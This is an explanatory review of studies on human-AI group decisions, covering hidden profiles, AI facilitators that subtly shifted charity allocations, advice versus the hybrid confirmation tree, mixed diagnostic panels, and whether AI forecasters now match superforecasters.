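With four candidates, a team that guessed would be right 25% of the time, so the teams without an AI did barely better than chance. Teams did much better when Alex had every fact. But most of this gain came from access to information, because Alex could list all the facts and name the best candidate. A team that copied its recommendation would have been right almost every time, so the teams did worse than Alex would have alone. Whether a group should take an AI's recommendation is a separate question from whether an AI can help it deliberate.

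Alex was much less useful when it had only the facts that a third team member would have had. As with the cities, more facts came up than in teams without an AI, but the decisions were no better. Alex recommended a wrong candidate because its own facts favored that candidate. Most teams rightly rejected the advice, but they also made little use of the facts behind it, which were accurate and which they needed. These students asked Alex to repeat its information more often, questioned it more and trusted it less than students whose Alex had all the facts. Zercher and colleagues think this happened because nobody in the room could confirm what Alex said.

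All eight teams in this group that chose correctly had a member who preferred the right candidate from the start. The comparison isn't perfect, since these teams had two people and the other teams had three. A newer model might also explain that its information was incomplete and ask the other members for theirs, as a good colleague in Alex's position would.

Groups of AI agents fail hidden profiles too, so replacing people with them doesn't remove the difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado reported in 2025 that groups of language models with the facts split between them did much worse than a single model with all the facts. An organisation that gives each department its own agent, with access only to that department's files, could therefore recreate the problem.

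### Dividing money between charities

Many group decisions have no correct answer. In a study at Google DeepMind, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide money among charities. Each group discussed three charities at a time for five minutes, and each member then proposed a split. The researchers gave away $7,200 based on these proposals, and groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence on where it went.

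In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held one discussion without help, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that asked questions when it found problems such as agreement without reasons. Both AIs ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The smaller study compared models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but this may be due more to the task than to the AI. Members already agreed closely after talking, with the median group scoring 91 out of 100 for consensus in the first round, which left little room for improvement.

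The facilitators didn't make participation more equal either. Members sent 15 messages per group without a facilitator and 14 with either one, and the gap between the most and least talkative members hardly changed. In the cities experiment, the AI did draw out the quietest members, but those groups had five people and ten minutes, so there was more silence to correct. Córdova and colleagues also found that members of their three-person committees spoke about equally with and without a facilitator.

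Participants still preferred having the AI. One of their most common reasons was that it included everyone, and some said it "made sure everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. That seems slightly too strong, since people can feel heard when someone acknowledges their point, even if they speak no more than before. But an organisation that wanted to know whether its quieter staff were influencing decisions couldn't find out by asking whether they liked the facilitator.

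In the smaller study, participants also preferred the models that wrote more. Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote well over 500 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100 to 120. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote less than half as much as the other two models, and the people in its groups wrote slightly more, but participants liked it least.

Most importantly, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. Nobody had told the AI to favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated proposals that were far from what others had suggested, and set them out more formally.

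For example, suppose two members want to give a charity 40% and 36%, and the third, without much thought, suggests 8%. In an unaided chat, the others might ignore the 8%. An AI summary that lists all three figures makes it look like a considered position, and the group may treat the average, 28%, as the natural compromise. If the third member had dropped the suggestion and agreed with the others, the charity would have received about 38%. An accurate summary can therefore change the result even if the AI that wrote it has no opinion about the charity.

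The evidence for this steering is good but incomplete. Parisi and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance, and they compared several charities, which makes a chance finding more likely. Even allowing for that, both reductions were too large to be plausibly due to chance (p < 0.001). The explanation about repeated proposals is less certain because it comes from reading conversations, not from an experiment that varied the summaries' content.

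The shift also doesn't show that the groups chose badly, because there is no correct amount to give to the Global Fund for Women. Perhaps unaided groups gave it too much out of politeness towards whoever spoke first. But people usually expect a facilitator to leave the decision to them, and these groups couldn't tell that it hadn't, because each saw only its own discussion, where a slightly smaller donation would have seemed ordinary. The researchers found the pattern only by comparing hundreds of discussions with and without the AI. A company that uses the same facilitator across its budget meetings could make the same comparison if it kept some meetings unaided.

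## Should AI advise each person or give a separate judgment?

In most of those experiments, the facilitator was supposed to leave the decision to people. An AI that can answer the question itself could instead advise people or give a separate judgment, and most research has tested it as an adviser.

### What advice does for one person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine studies of different tasks, the researchers measured gaps in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores (0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one). On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone in the same experiment.

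The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Two of the experiments show the pattern clearly because they used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI with the same accuracy.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with advice |
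|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird-watchers could catch many of the AI's mistakes. The people reading hotel reviews were barely better than chance, and would have scored 73% by always copying the AI.

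Most of those systems were older classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone or AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have misread some, but the findings were much the same as the earlier review's, even though the studies were almost entirely different.

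This benchmark is hard to beat because researchers can pick the better of person and AI after seeing both scores. A hospital can do so only if it has tested both on its own patients.

### Too much wrong advice, too little right advice

An adviser helps only if people can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists were misled less, but their accuracy also fell. The review also describes recruiters who read applications less carefully when they had a better AI, and who did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

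Wrong AI advice lowers people's accuracy even on tasks where advice helps overall. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalysed three tasks on which advised people had beaten both unaided people and the AI. Advice raised their accuracy by 6 to 25 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but on all 23 questions it got wrong, advised people did worse than unaided ones. Overall, advised people achieved 21% to 38% of the gain possible if they had taken the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise answered as they would have alone.

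People also reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets in which people had judged things like skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes and hotel reviews. People mostly kept their first answers. They switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

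The effect on accuracy follows from four numbers. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, independently. The person takes a share *t* of the correct advice that contradicts them and a share *w* of the wrong advice that does. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees, the advised person is right with probability

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*at*

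The three terms cover cases where both were right, where the person rejected bad advice, and where the person accepted good advice. With *h* = 0.7, *a* = 0.8, *t* = 0.34 and *w* = 0.2, the sum is 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or about 75%, which is five points better than the person alone and five points worse than the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues use this model to distinguish between a poor ability to tell good advice from bad and a general reluctance to change one's mind. In the hotel reviews they studied, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have gained a lot by accepting the AI's advice more often. In a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting more advice would not have helped. People needed to get better at spotting which advice was wrong.

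It isn't clear that explanations help people do this. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 review found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways.

### What advice does to a group

Advice that helps each person may make a group perform worse. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) asked whether AI advice reduces "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. Participants sorted 100 photographs into ten classes, such as breeds of dog. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from an AI that got 77 of the photographs right. The advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike, and simulated groups of advised people did worse than groups without AI.

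*Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, a later analysis of the same answers by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, shows how this depends on the photograph. It fits straight lines that predict accuracy from how sure the AI was, for groups of one to ten people.

| How sure the AI was | One person alone | One person with advice | Ten people alone | Ten people with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 61% | 83% | 62% |
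| 77% | 68% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| 95% | 73% | 94% | 89% | 99% |

Unaided people did much better as a group than alone, but ten advised people did hardly better than one. On photographs where the AI was unsure, the advised group lost about 21 points because its members had followed the same bad suggestions. On easy photographs, the advised group did better than the unaided group. In the middle row, which is close to the average for the whole set, the advised group trailed by only about three points. So the 2021 conclusion that groups with AI are "far less effective" fits the hard photographs much better than the whole set.

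A third set of participants also saw how sure the AI was. On the fitted lines for the middle row, one such person is at 80% and a group of ten is at 87%, the same as ten people without advice. Showing the AI's confidence is an easy remedy if the result holds up elsewhere, though on the hardest photographs these groups still did much worse than unaided ones. The 2021 paper proposes personalising the advice, so that members don't all receive the same suggestion.

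Advice doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a score for errors that participants had in common fell from 47 without AI to 26 with it, and simulated committees gained more from pooling their answers by vote. Without AI, participants were right 67.8% of the time and their committees 70.5%, but the committees would have reached 75.6% if participants' errors had been independent. The unaided participants may already have shared a misunderstanding that the AI corrected, whereas in the photograph experiment advised people seem to have mainly shared the AI's own mistakes.

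### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree is a simple way to use the AI as a separate judge. Suppose a doctor and an AI each read a patient's chart and choose between two diagnoses without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that diagnosis stands. If they differ, a second doctor reads the chart independently and breaks the tie.

The tree is right in three situations. The probabilities below assume that each doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, all independently.

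| First doctor | AI | Second doctor | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | *h·a* | 0.560 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | *h*(1 − *a*)*h* | 0.098 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − *h*)*a·h* | 0.168 |
| | | | Total | 0.826 |

The tree is right in 82.6% of cases, compared with 80% for the AI alone, 78.4% for a majority vote of three doctors, 75% for the advised doctor from the previous example and 70% for one doctor. The doctor and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so each diagnosis takes 1.38 doctors on average. A three-doctor vote takes 2.42 if the third doctor is called only to break a tie.

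Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the adviser arrangement on their ten datasets, which held 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. They took answers people had already given without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and worked out the decision the tree would have produced. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

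The gain came from cases in which the AI was right. In those cases the tree beat advised people by 10.4 points, because tie-breakers, who hadn't committed to an answer, sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as advised people switched to its answer. When the AI was wrong, the tree did 11.9 points worse than advised people and 17.2 points worse than people working alone. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases an AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

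Patients whose cases the AI gets wrong would be better off with an unaided doctor, but the hospital can't know in advance who they are. The balance could also reverse on unusual cases, which an AI may get wrong far more than 23% of the time.

The tree also needs more people. It required a second opinion in 22% (book reviews) to 49% (hotel reviews) of cases, while the advised person worked alone, so some of the 4.45 points come from extra human effort. That effort may still be worthwhile. A hospital could have junior doctors answer first and keep its best diagnosticians for the ties. The weakest third of people gained 8 points more from the tree than from advice, compared with 1.9 points more for the strongest third.

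The evidence here doesn't show that the tree works in a real ward, where a tie-breaker would know that someone disagreed with the AI and might guess who. Like any vote, the tree also can't solve a hidden profile.

### Groups that mix people and AI

The tree needs a fixed list of options, but doctors don't start with one. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases for which physicians had already typed 40,762 diagnoses. Five language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five possible diagnoses per case.

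Software matched different names for the same condition. Each diagnosis then earned 1 point for first place on a list, ½ for second and ⅓ for third, multiplied by a weight based on that source's accuracy on other cases. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists a chest infection first and a blood clot second, and an AI with a weight of 1.2 lists a clot first and a morphine overdose second. The clot scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, the infection 1 and the overdose 0.6. So the AI can add a diagnosis that no physician had thought of, which a vote between two fixed options doesn't allow.

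Groups that combined physicians and AI models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only one kind. All five models together outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding even one physician still helped because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the AI left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Current models are much stronger than these five, so physicians presumably have fewer of their mistakes to correct.

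In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) had people and 18 language models judge whether news headlines were real or had been altered by swapping groups, such as men and women. For each pair of judges, they computed a statistic called *Q*, which is 0 when the two judges' successes are unrelated and 1 when their successes and failures line up as closely as possible. It averaged 0.39 between people and 0.86 between models. By the same reasoning as the error-correlation formula given earlier, ten models may therefore be little better than one.

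They then tested groups of eight. The weighted method learned, from other headlines with known answers, whom to trust on which topic.

| Group of eight | Simple average | Weighted by topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 75% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65% | 70% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64% | 78% |
| Strongest models | 65% | 75% |
| People and strongest models | 68% | 81% |

A simple average of people and randomly chosen models did slightly worse than the models alone. The mixture did better only when the researchers chose strong models or weighted the members, and the gain was largest when they did both. Weighting helped people far more than it helped models, because different people were good at different topics. Weighting requires a record of past answers that someone has checked, which a team forecasting sales may have but a hiring committee usually won't. The study used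 a single set of headlines on which the average person scored only 55%, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work.

### Is this better judgment or better combining?

In the tree and in the mixed groups, people give the same answers they would have given without AI, so their own judgment does not improve. The gain comes from adding another competent judge and a sensible rule, and the group would lose it if the AI disappeared. In terms of the four claims set out earlier, this makes the group's conclusions more accurate without making its members better at reaching them. A patient with a correct diagnosis has no reason to mind, but it matters more to an organisation that expects its staff to cope when the AI fails or to explain the decision afterwards.

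An experiment in which AIs argued opposite sides comes closer to improving people's own judgment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, for example on whether a US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic aviation market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one statement, and people chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one.

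These people changed their own minds after hearing the arguments, which neither the tree nor a weighted average can make them do. But the gain is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score 50%, so some participants may only have moved from a misleading first impression to something near a guess. On a related question that the debate had not covered, accuracy was 58.4%, which was not reliably above chance.

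Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' answers. Majority votes reached 62.5%, and votes weighted by the judges' confidence reached 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Most of this rise came from the debate, since individuals in the same pool scored 61.3% after reading it. Letting people discuss their answers brought no further gain.

The mixed panel in this study, in which one person deliberated with two AIs, did not work as well. The person's accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but these changes could easily be due to chance. Each AI had instructions to argue for one of the two answers rather than judge independently, so this result isn't evidence against the tree. AI-only panels did not gain significantly from voting. When three copies of one model deliberated, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%)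 than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Panels of seven that used different models improved with deliberation, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### When the AI outgrows the people

The argument for combining weakens as AI improves. The tree overrules the AI only when both doctors disagree with it. Two independent doctors who are each right 70% of the time give the same answer in 58% of cases and are both right in 49%, so when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, overruling it does more harm than good. The next table keeps the doctors at 70% and, for the adviser arrangement, uses the same rates of taking advice as before.

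| AI alone | Doctor with advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 70% |
| 70% | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% |
| 99% | 80% | 91% |

Even with a perfect AI, the tree would be right only 91% of the time, because both doctors are wrong in 9% of cases and would outvote the AI. The advised doctor would be right even less often, although real doctors would probably take more advice from an AI that was nearly always right.

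*The hybrid confirmation tree* tested the method on six datasets, including skin cancer, geopolitical forecasting and predictions of rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human answers. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets. In five of them, people's answers were closer to one another's than to the AI's, so a second person often repeated the first one's mistake.

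There are still reasons to keep the two people. If the AI is no better than chance on some new kind of case, the tree is still no worse than a single doctor, as the first row of the table shows. Berger and colleagues also point out that the law can hold a human expert responsible for a decision but not an algorithm, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. These are good reasons, but they concern safety and accountability. Once the AI is far more accurate than the doctors, an organisation that keeps the two people for these reasons gives up some accuracy.

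Another possibility is to divide the cases between people and AI. The later analysis of the photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues calculated the best way to use human effort when there was enough for an average of one human answer per photograph. The best allocation left the 64 easiest photographs to the AI alone, gave the next 16 to one person with AI advice, and gave the 20 hardest to groups of four or five people without AI. In simulations, this scored 19.5 points higher than having one unaided person judge each photograph. Leaving everything to the AI gained 8.9 points over the same baseline, and advising one person on every photograph gained 11.7. This fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that people and AI do better together when they divide the work.

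The method depends on knowing which cases are hard for the AI, and the AI's stated confidence may not be a good guide. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Using its confidence to decide when to rely on people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between them could have added only about nine points. To find out whether its members could add more to its own AI's accuracy, a group can have them write down their answers before they see the AI's, then compare both with what turns out to be true.

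## Does AI assistance make forecasters more accurate?

Forecasting is one of the few kinds of judgment on which researchers can fairly score people, an AI and the two together. Forecasters write down probabilities before anyone knows what will happen, and later find out how close they came. A hiring committee never learns how the rejected candidates would have turned out, but a panel that put a 70% chance on a government falling by New Year will know in January whether it did. When the forecast is made, nobody can look up the answer and no AI can have memorised it.

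### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a tournament in 2011 asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as prime minister of Italy before 1 January 2012, and he resigned in November 2011. A forecaster who had said 70% was off by 0.3 and scored 0.3² = 0.09. If Berlusconi had stayed, the same forecast would have scored 0.7² = 0.49. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

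Forecasters get their lowest expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 seven times out of ten and 0.49 the other three, for an average of 0.21. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 seven times and 0.81 three times, for an average of 0.25. In general, forecasting *q* when the true chance is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the average score, here 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is a squared error, so by the diversity prediction theorem the average of several forecasts never scores worse than the forecasters do on average.

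### What teams added before AI

Starting in 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting world events. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the questions were the kind intelligence analysts face, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. One group, the Good Judgment Project, also used the tournament to run experiments, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

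In the first year, researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see how everyone else's forecasts were spread, or to work in online teams of up to 25 that shared news and criticised one another's reasons. People who saw the spread were more accurate than those who forecast alone without it, and team members were more accurate still. *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, in Pharmacy Times, put the teams' advantage over individuals at about 10%.

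The table shows average second-year scores, grouped by how far into a question's lifetime people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for both outcomes (the event happens or it doesn't). This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question compared with counting only one outcome, so always forecasting 50% would score 0.5.

| Second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
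|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| In a team of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The researchers put the 60 most accurate people of the first year, the superforecasters, into five teams of 12. Their scores didn't drift back towards the average, as they should have if these people had merely been lucky. But the researchers picked them for their record, so the table can't show how much of their lead came from working together.

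The training took about 45 minutes and taught habits such as asking how often similar events have happened before. It contained no news about Italy or the South China Sea, yet it improved accuracy in both years. So part of forecasting skill is weighing facts, whoever finds them. Teams could help people both find facts and weigh them, since members shared articles as well as arguments. People who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2 in each year.

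These are individual members' scores, so they show that working in a team made people better forecasters, but not that the average of 15 people who talk is more accurate than the average of 15 who don't. People who talk might agree more, which would reduce the benefit of averaging. Mellers and colleagues were aware of this and list the errors that discussion can spread. Still, it would be hard to design a better experiment for a group that wants to improve its members' judgment and not only its average forecast.

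### A good assistant and a bad one

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant that they could consult as much as they liked. For one group, the researchers designed the assistant to give advice in the style of a superforecaster. For another, they designed it to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The control group had a less advanced model that didn't make or discuss predictions.

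Both groups with the stronger model were more accurate than the control group, by between 24% and 28%. Because the control group also had an AI, this difference measures the benefit of a better assistant over a worse one. The benefit of having an assistant over having none could be larger or smaller.

Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped almost as much as the good one. This is partly due to one question on which a few answers were extreme. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, which is closer to what one would expect. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and it leaves only five questions. With nearly a thousand participants, the experiment measures the effect on those questions quite precisely, but it gives only a rough idea of the effect on other questions. Schoenegger and colleagues call for more research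 into how robust the pattern is.

Several things could explain why people gained from an adviser built to be wrong. It was still a strong model, and may have told people useful things about the subject before drawing the wrong conclusion from them. Explaining a question to a chatbot may have made people think about it for longer. Or they may have noticed the overconfidence and allowed for it. The control group's assistant differed in several of these respects at once, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

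Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether the assistants made people's predictions so alike that the crowd's average became less accurate, and found no consistent sign of it. In the photograph experiment described earlier, by contrast, advised people's answers became much more alike and groups lost accuracy on the hard pictures. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone in that experiment saw the same suggestion, while the forecasters each had their own conversation and could ignore the number at the end. Also, with only six questions, a moderate loss of diversity could easily go unnoticed.

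### Three styles of use

An average gain can hide large differences between people. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, looked for such differences in a pilot study with questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People there buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a $1 contract that sells for 30 cents implies about a 30% chance of the event.

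Ming recruited adults by flyer in Berkeley, California, and put 78 of them into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four language models (two small open ones, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Pro). Each team considered ten questions about economics, business or international relations that would settle between November 2025 and January 2026, and each member entered a forecast. Afterwards Ming sorted the AI users by how they had used the model. "Automators" mostly adopted its answer, "validators" used it to check a guess they already had, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it while doing their own reasoning.

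| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Teams without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

Weighted by group size, the 42 people with AI had an average score of about 0.136, hardly better than the people without it and much worse than the AI alone. The Validators would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The Cyborgs beat each of the four models, though their lead over the models' average could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Their average was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming describes them as matching or beating it.

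Ming warns against relying too heavily on this result. Two of the three styles have only nine people each, and because nobody assigned people to a style, the comparison can't show that style caused the difference in accuracy. Team members also talked to one another, so nine people may amount to far fewer than nine independent cases. Some of the scores are puzzling too. If the Automators copied their models' forecasts, they should have scored about 0.055, but they scored nearly twice that.

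The questions also seem to have been easy, at least for anyone following the market. Putting 81% on the correct answer every time would give a score of 0.035. A participant who looked up the Polymarket price would have scored about the same as a Cyborg. Ming plans a larger trial that assigns styles where possible and sets when people forecast relative to the market.

The Cyborgs differed from the other AI users mainly in intellectual humility, curiosity and the habit of taking other people's perspectives. Measured intelligence predicted accuracy among people working without AI (correlation about 0.45) but not among people working with it. Ming also gave a separate 30 people a small model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Nine of them (30%) became Cyborgs, compared with nine people (21%) in the main group. People who would otherwise have copied the answer did no better than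 people without AI. Nearly everybody hated the model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

### Have machines caught up with superforecasters?

In the pilot, the AI alone beat nearly everyone who used it. How good AI forecasters have become was much debated in 2026. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay Scott Alexander published that July, reports meeting a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are hard to assess because founders whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it. AI forecasters are usually ordinary models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that takes them through a long process of research and checking.

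Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a more careful answer in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported results from its own test. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from public prediction platforms ("market questions") and the rest from statistical series such as share prices ("dataset questions"). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the models can't have seen the answers in training, because they must forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

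The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. The institute says only that parity is likely, which seems right, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

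Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, published *Not So Fast* in reply. The company has a clear commercial interest, but several of its points are good. The superforecasters answered in July 2024 and the institute has not asked them again, so it compares today's AI with a statistical extrapolation from two-year-old human forecasts. Those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas the company's forecasters discuss their questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment also thinks that some of the "market questions" are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

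It matters somewhat that the superforecasters in the baseline worked alone, since discussion helped members of the Good Judgment Project's teams. But the institute used the median of several superforecasters' answers, so its baseline still benefited from averaging. A reader who commented on *How well can large language models predict the future*, the institute's earlier update on the benchmark, called it a bit unfair to compare a single AI with the median of a crowd and asked for a comparison between one AI and one superforecaster.

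### Copying the market

Good Judgment argues that AI models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A model that repeats the price will appear as accurate as the market without adding any information.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares 527 forecasters on the benchmark with the market price they were shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with edges over the market of about the same size. On the 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100.

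The humans could also see the market price. One superforecaster wrote in their notes, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So copying can't explain why Cassi matched the humans, because both started from the same number and improved on it by about the same amount. Both have a small edge that nearly every other entrant lacks.

Dominus also found that scores published in different months aren't comparable, because the benchmark rescales everyone's results as its pool of questions gets harder. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported the superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, behind Cassi's 76.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the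 worst of these problems, but it had published no results by early December.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run live contests between AI systems and professional forecasters it picks for their track records. The professionals also work in a way that is closer to what Good Judgment recommends. They have three days for each question, can see one another's forecasts, and can argue in the comments. Metaculus hides their answers from the bots.

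Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* cover January to May 2026. They compare ten professionals with the ten bots that did best on other questions. Both groups forecast 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the true outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The next table converts the average scores into probabilities, assuming the professionals gave the true outcome 60%.

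| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Spring (Q2) 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals won both 2026 rounds, but by margins far too small to tell from luck. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In summer only four did, and bots took four of the top ten places. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals led every contest "by a large margin". That was true of most earlier rounds but no longer is.

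Large teams of bots did worse than small ones. In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and performance fell as teams grew beyond ten. Weak members lower the performance of a team of bots, as they do in any crowd, and many of the bots may also be near-copies of one another.

All the contest's questions settle within months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2035. The professionals may also have used AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. To the extent that the professionals did so, the near-tie is between AI alone and skilled people with AI, which would be a discouraging result for the people. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but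 had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and has since changed position.

### Adding an AI to the market price

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents research a question independently and a supervisor looks into their disagreements. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price (0.126 against 0.111, where lower is better), but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market price alone.

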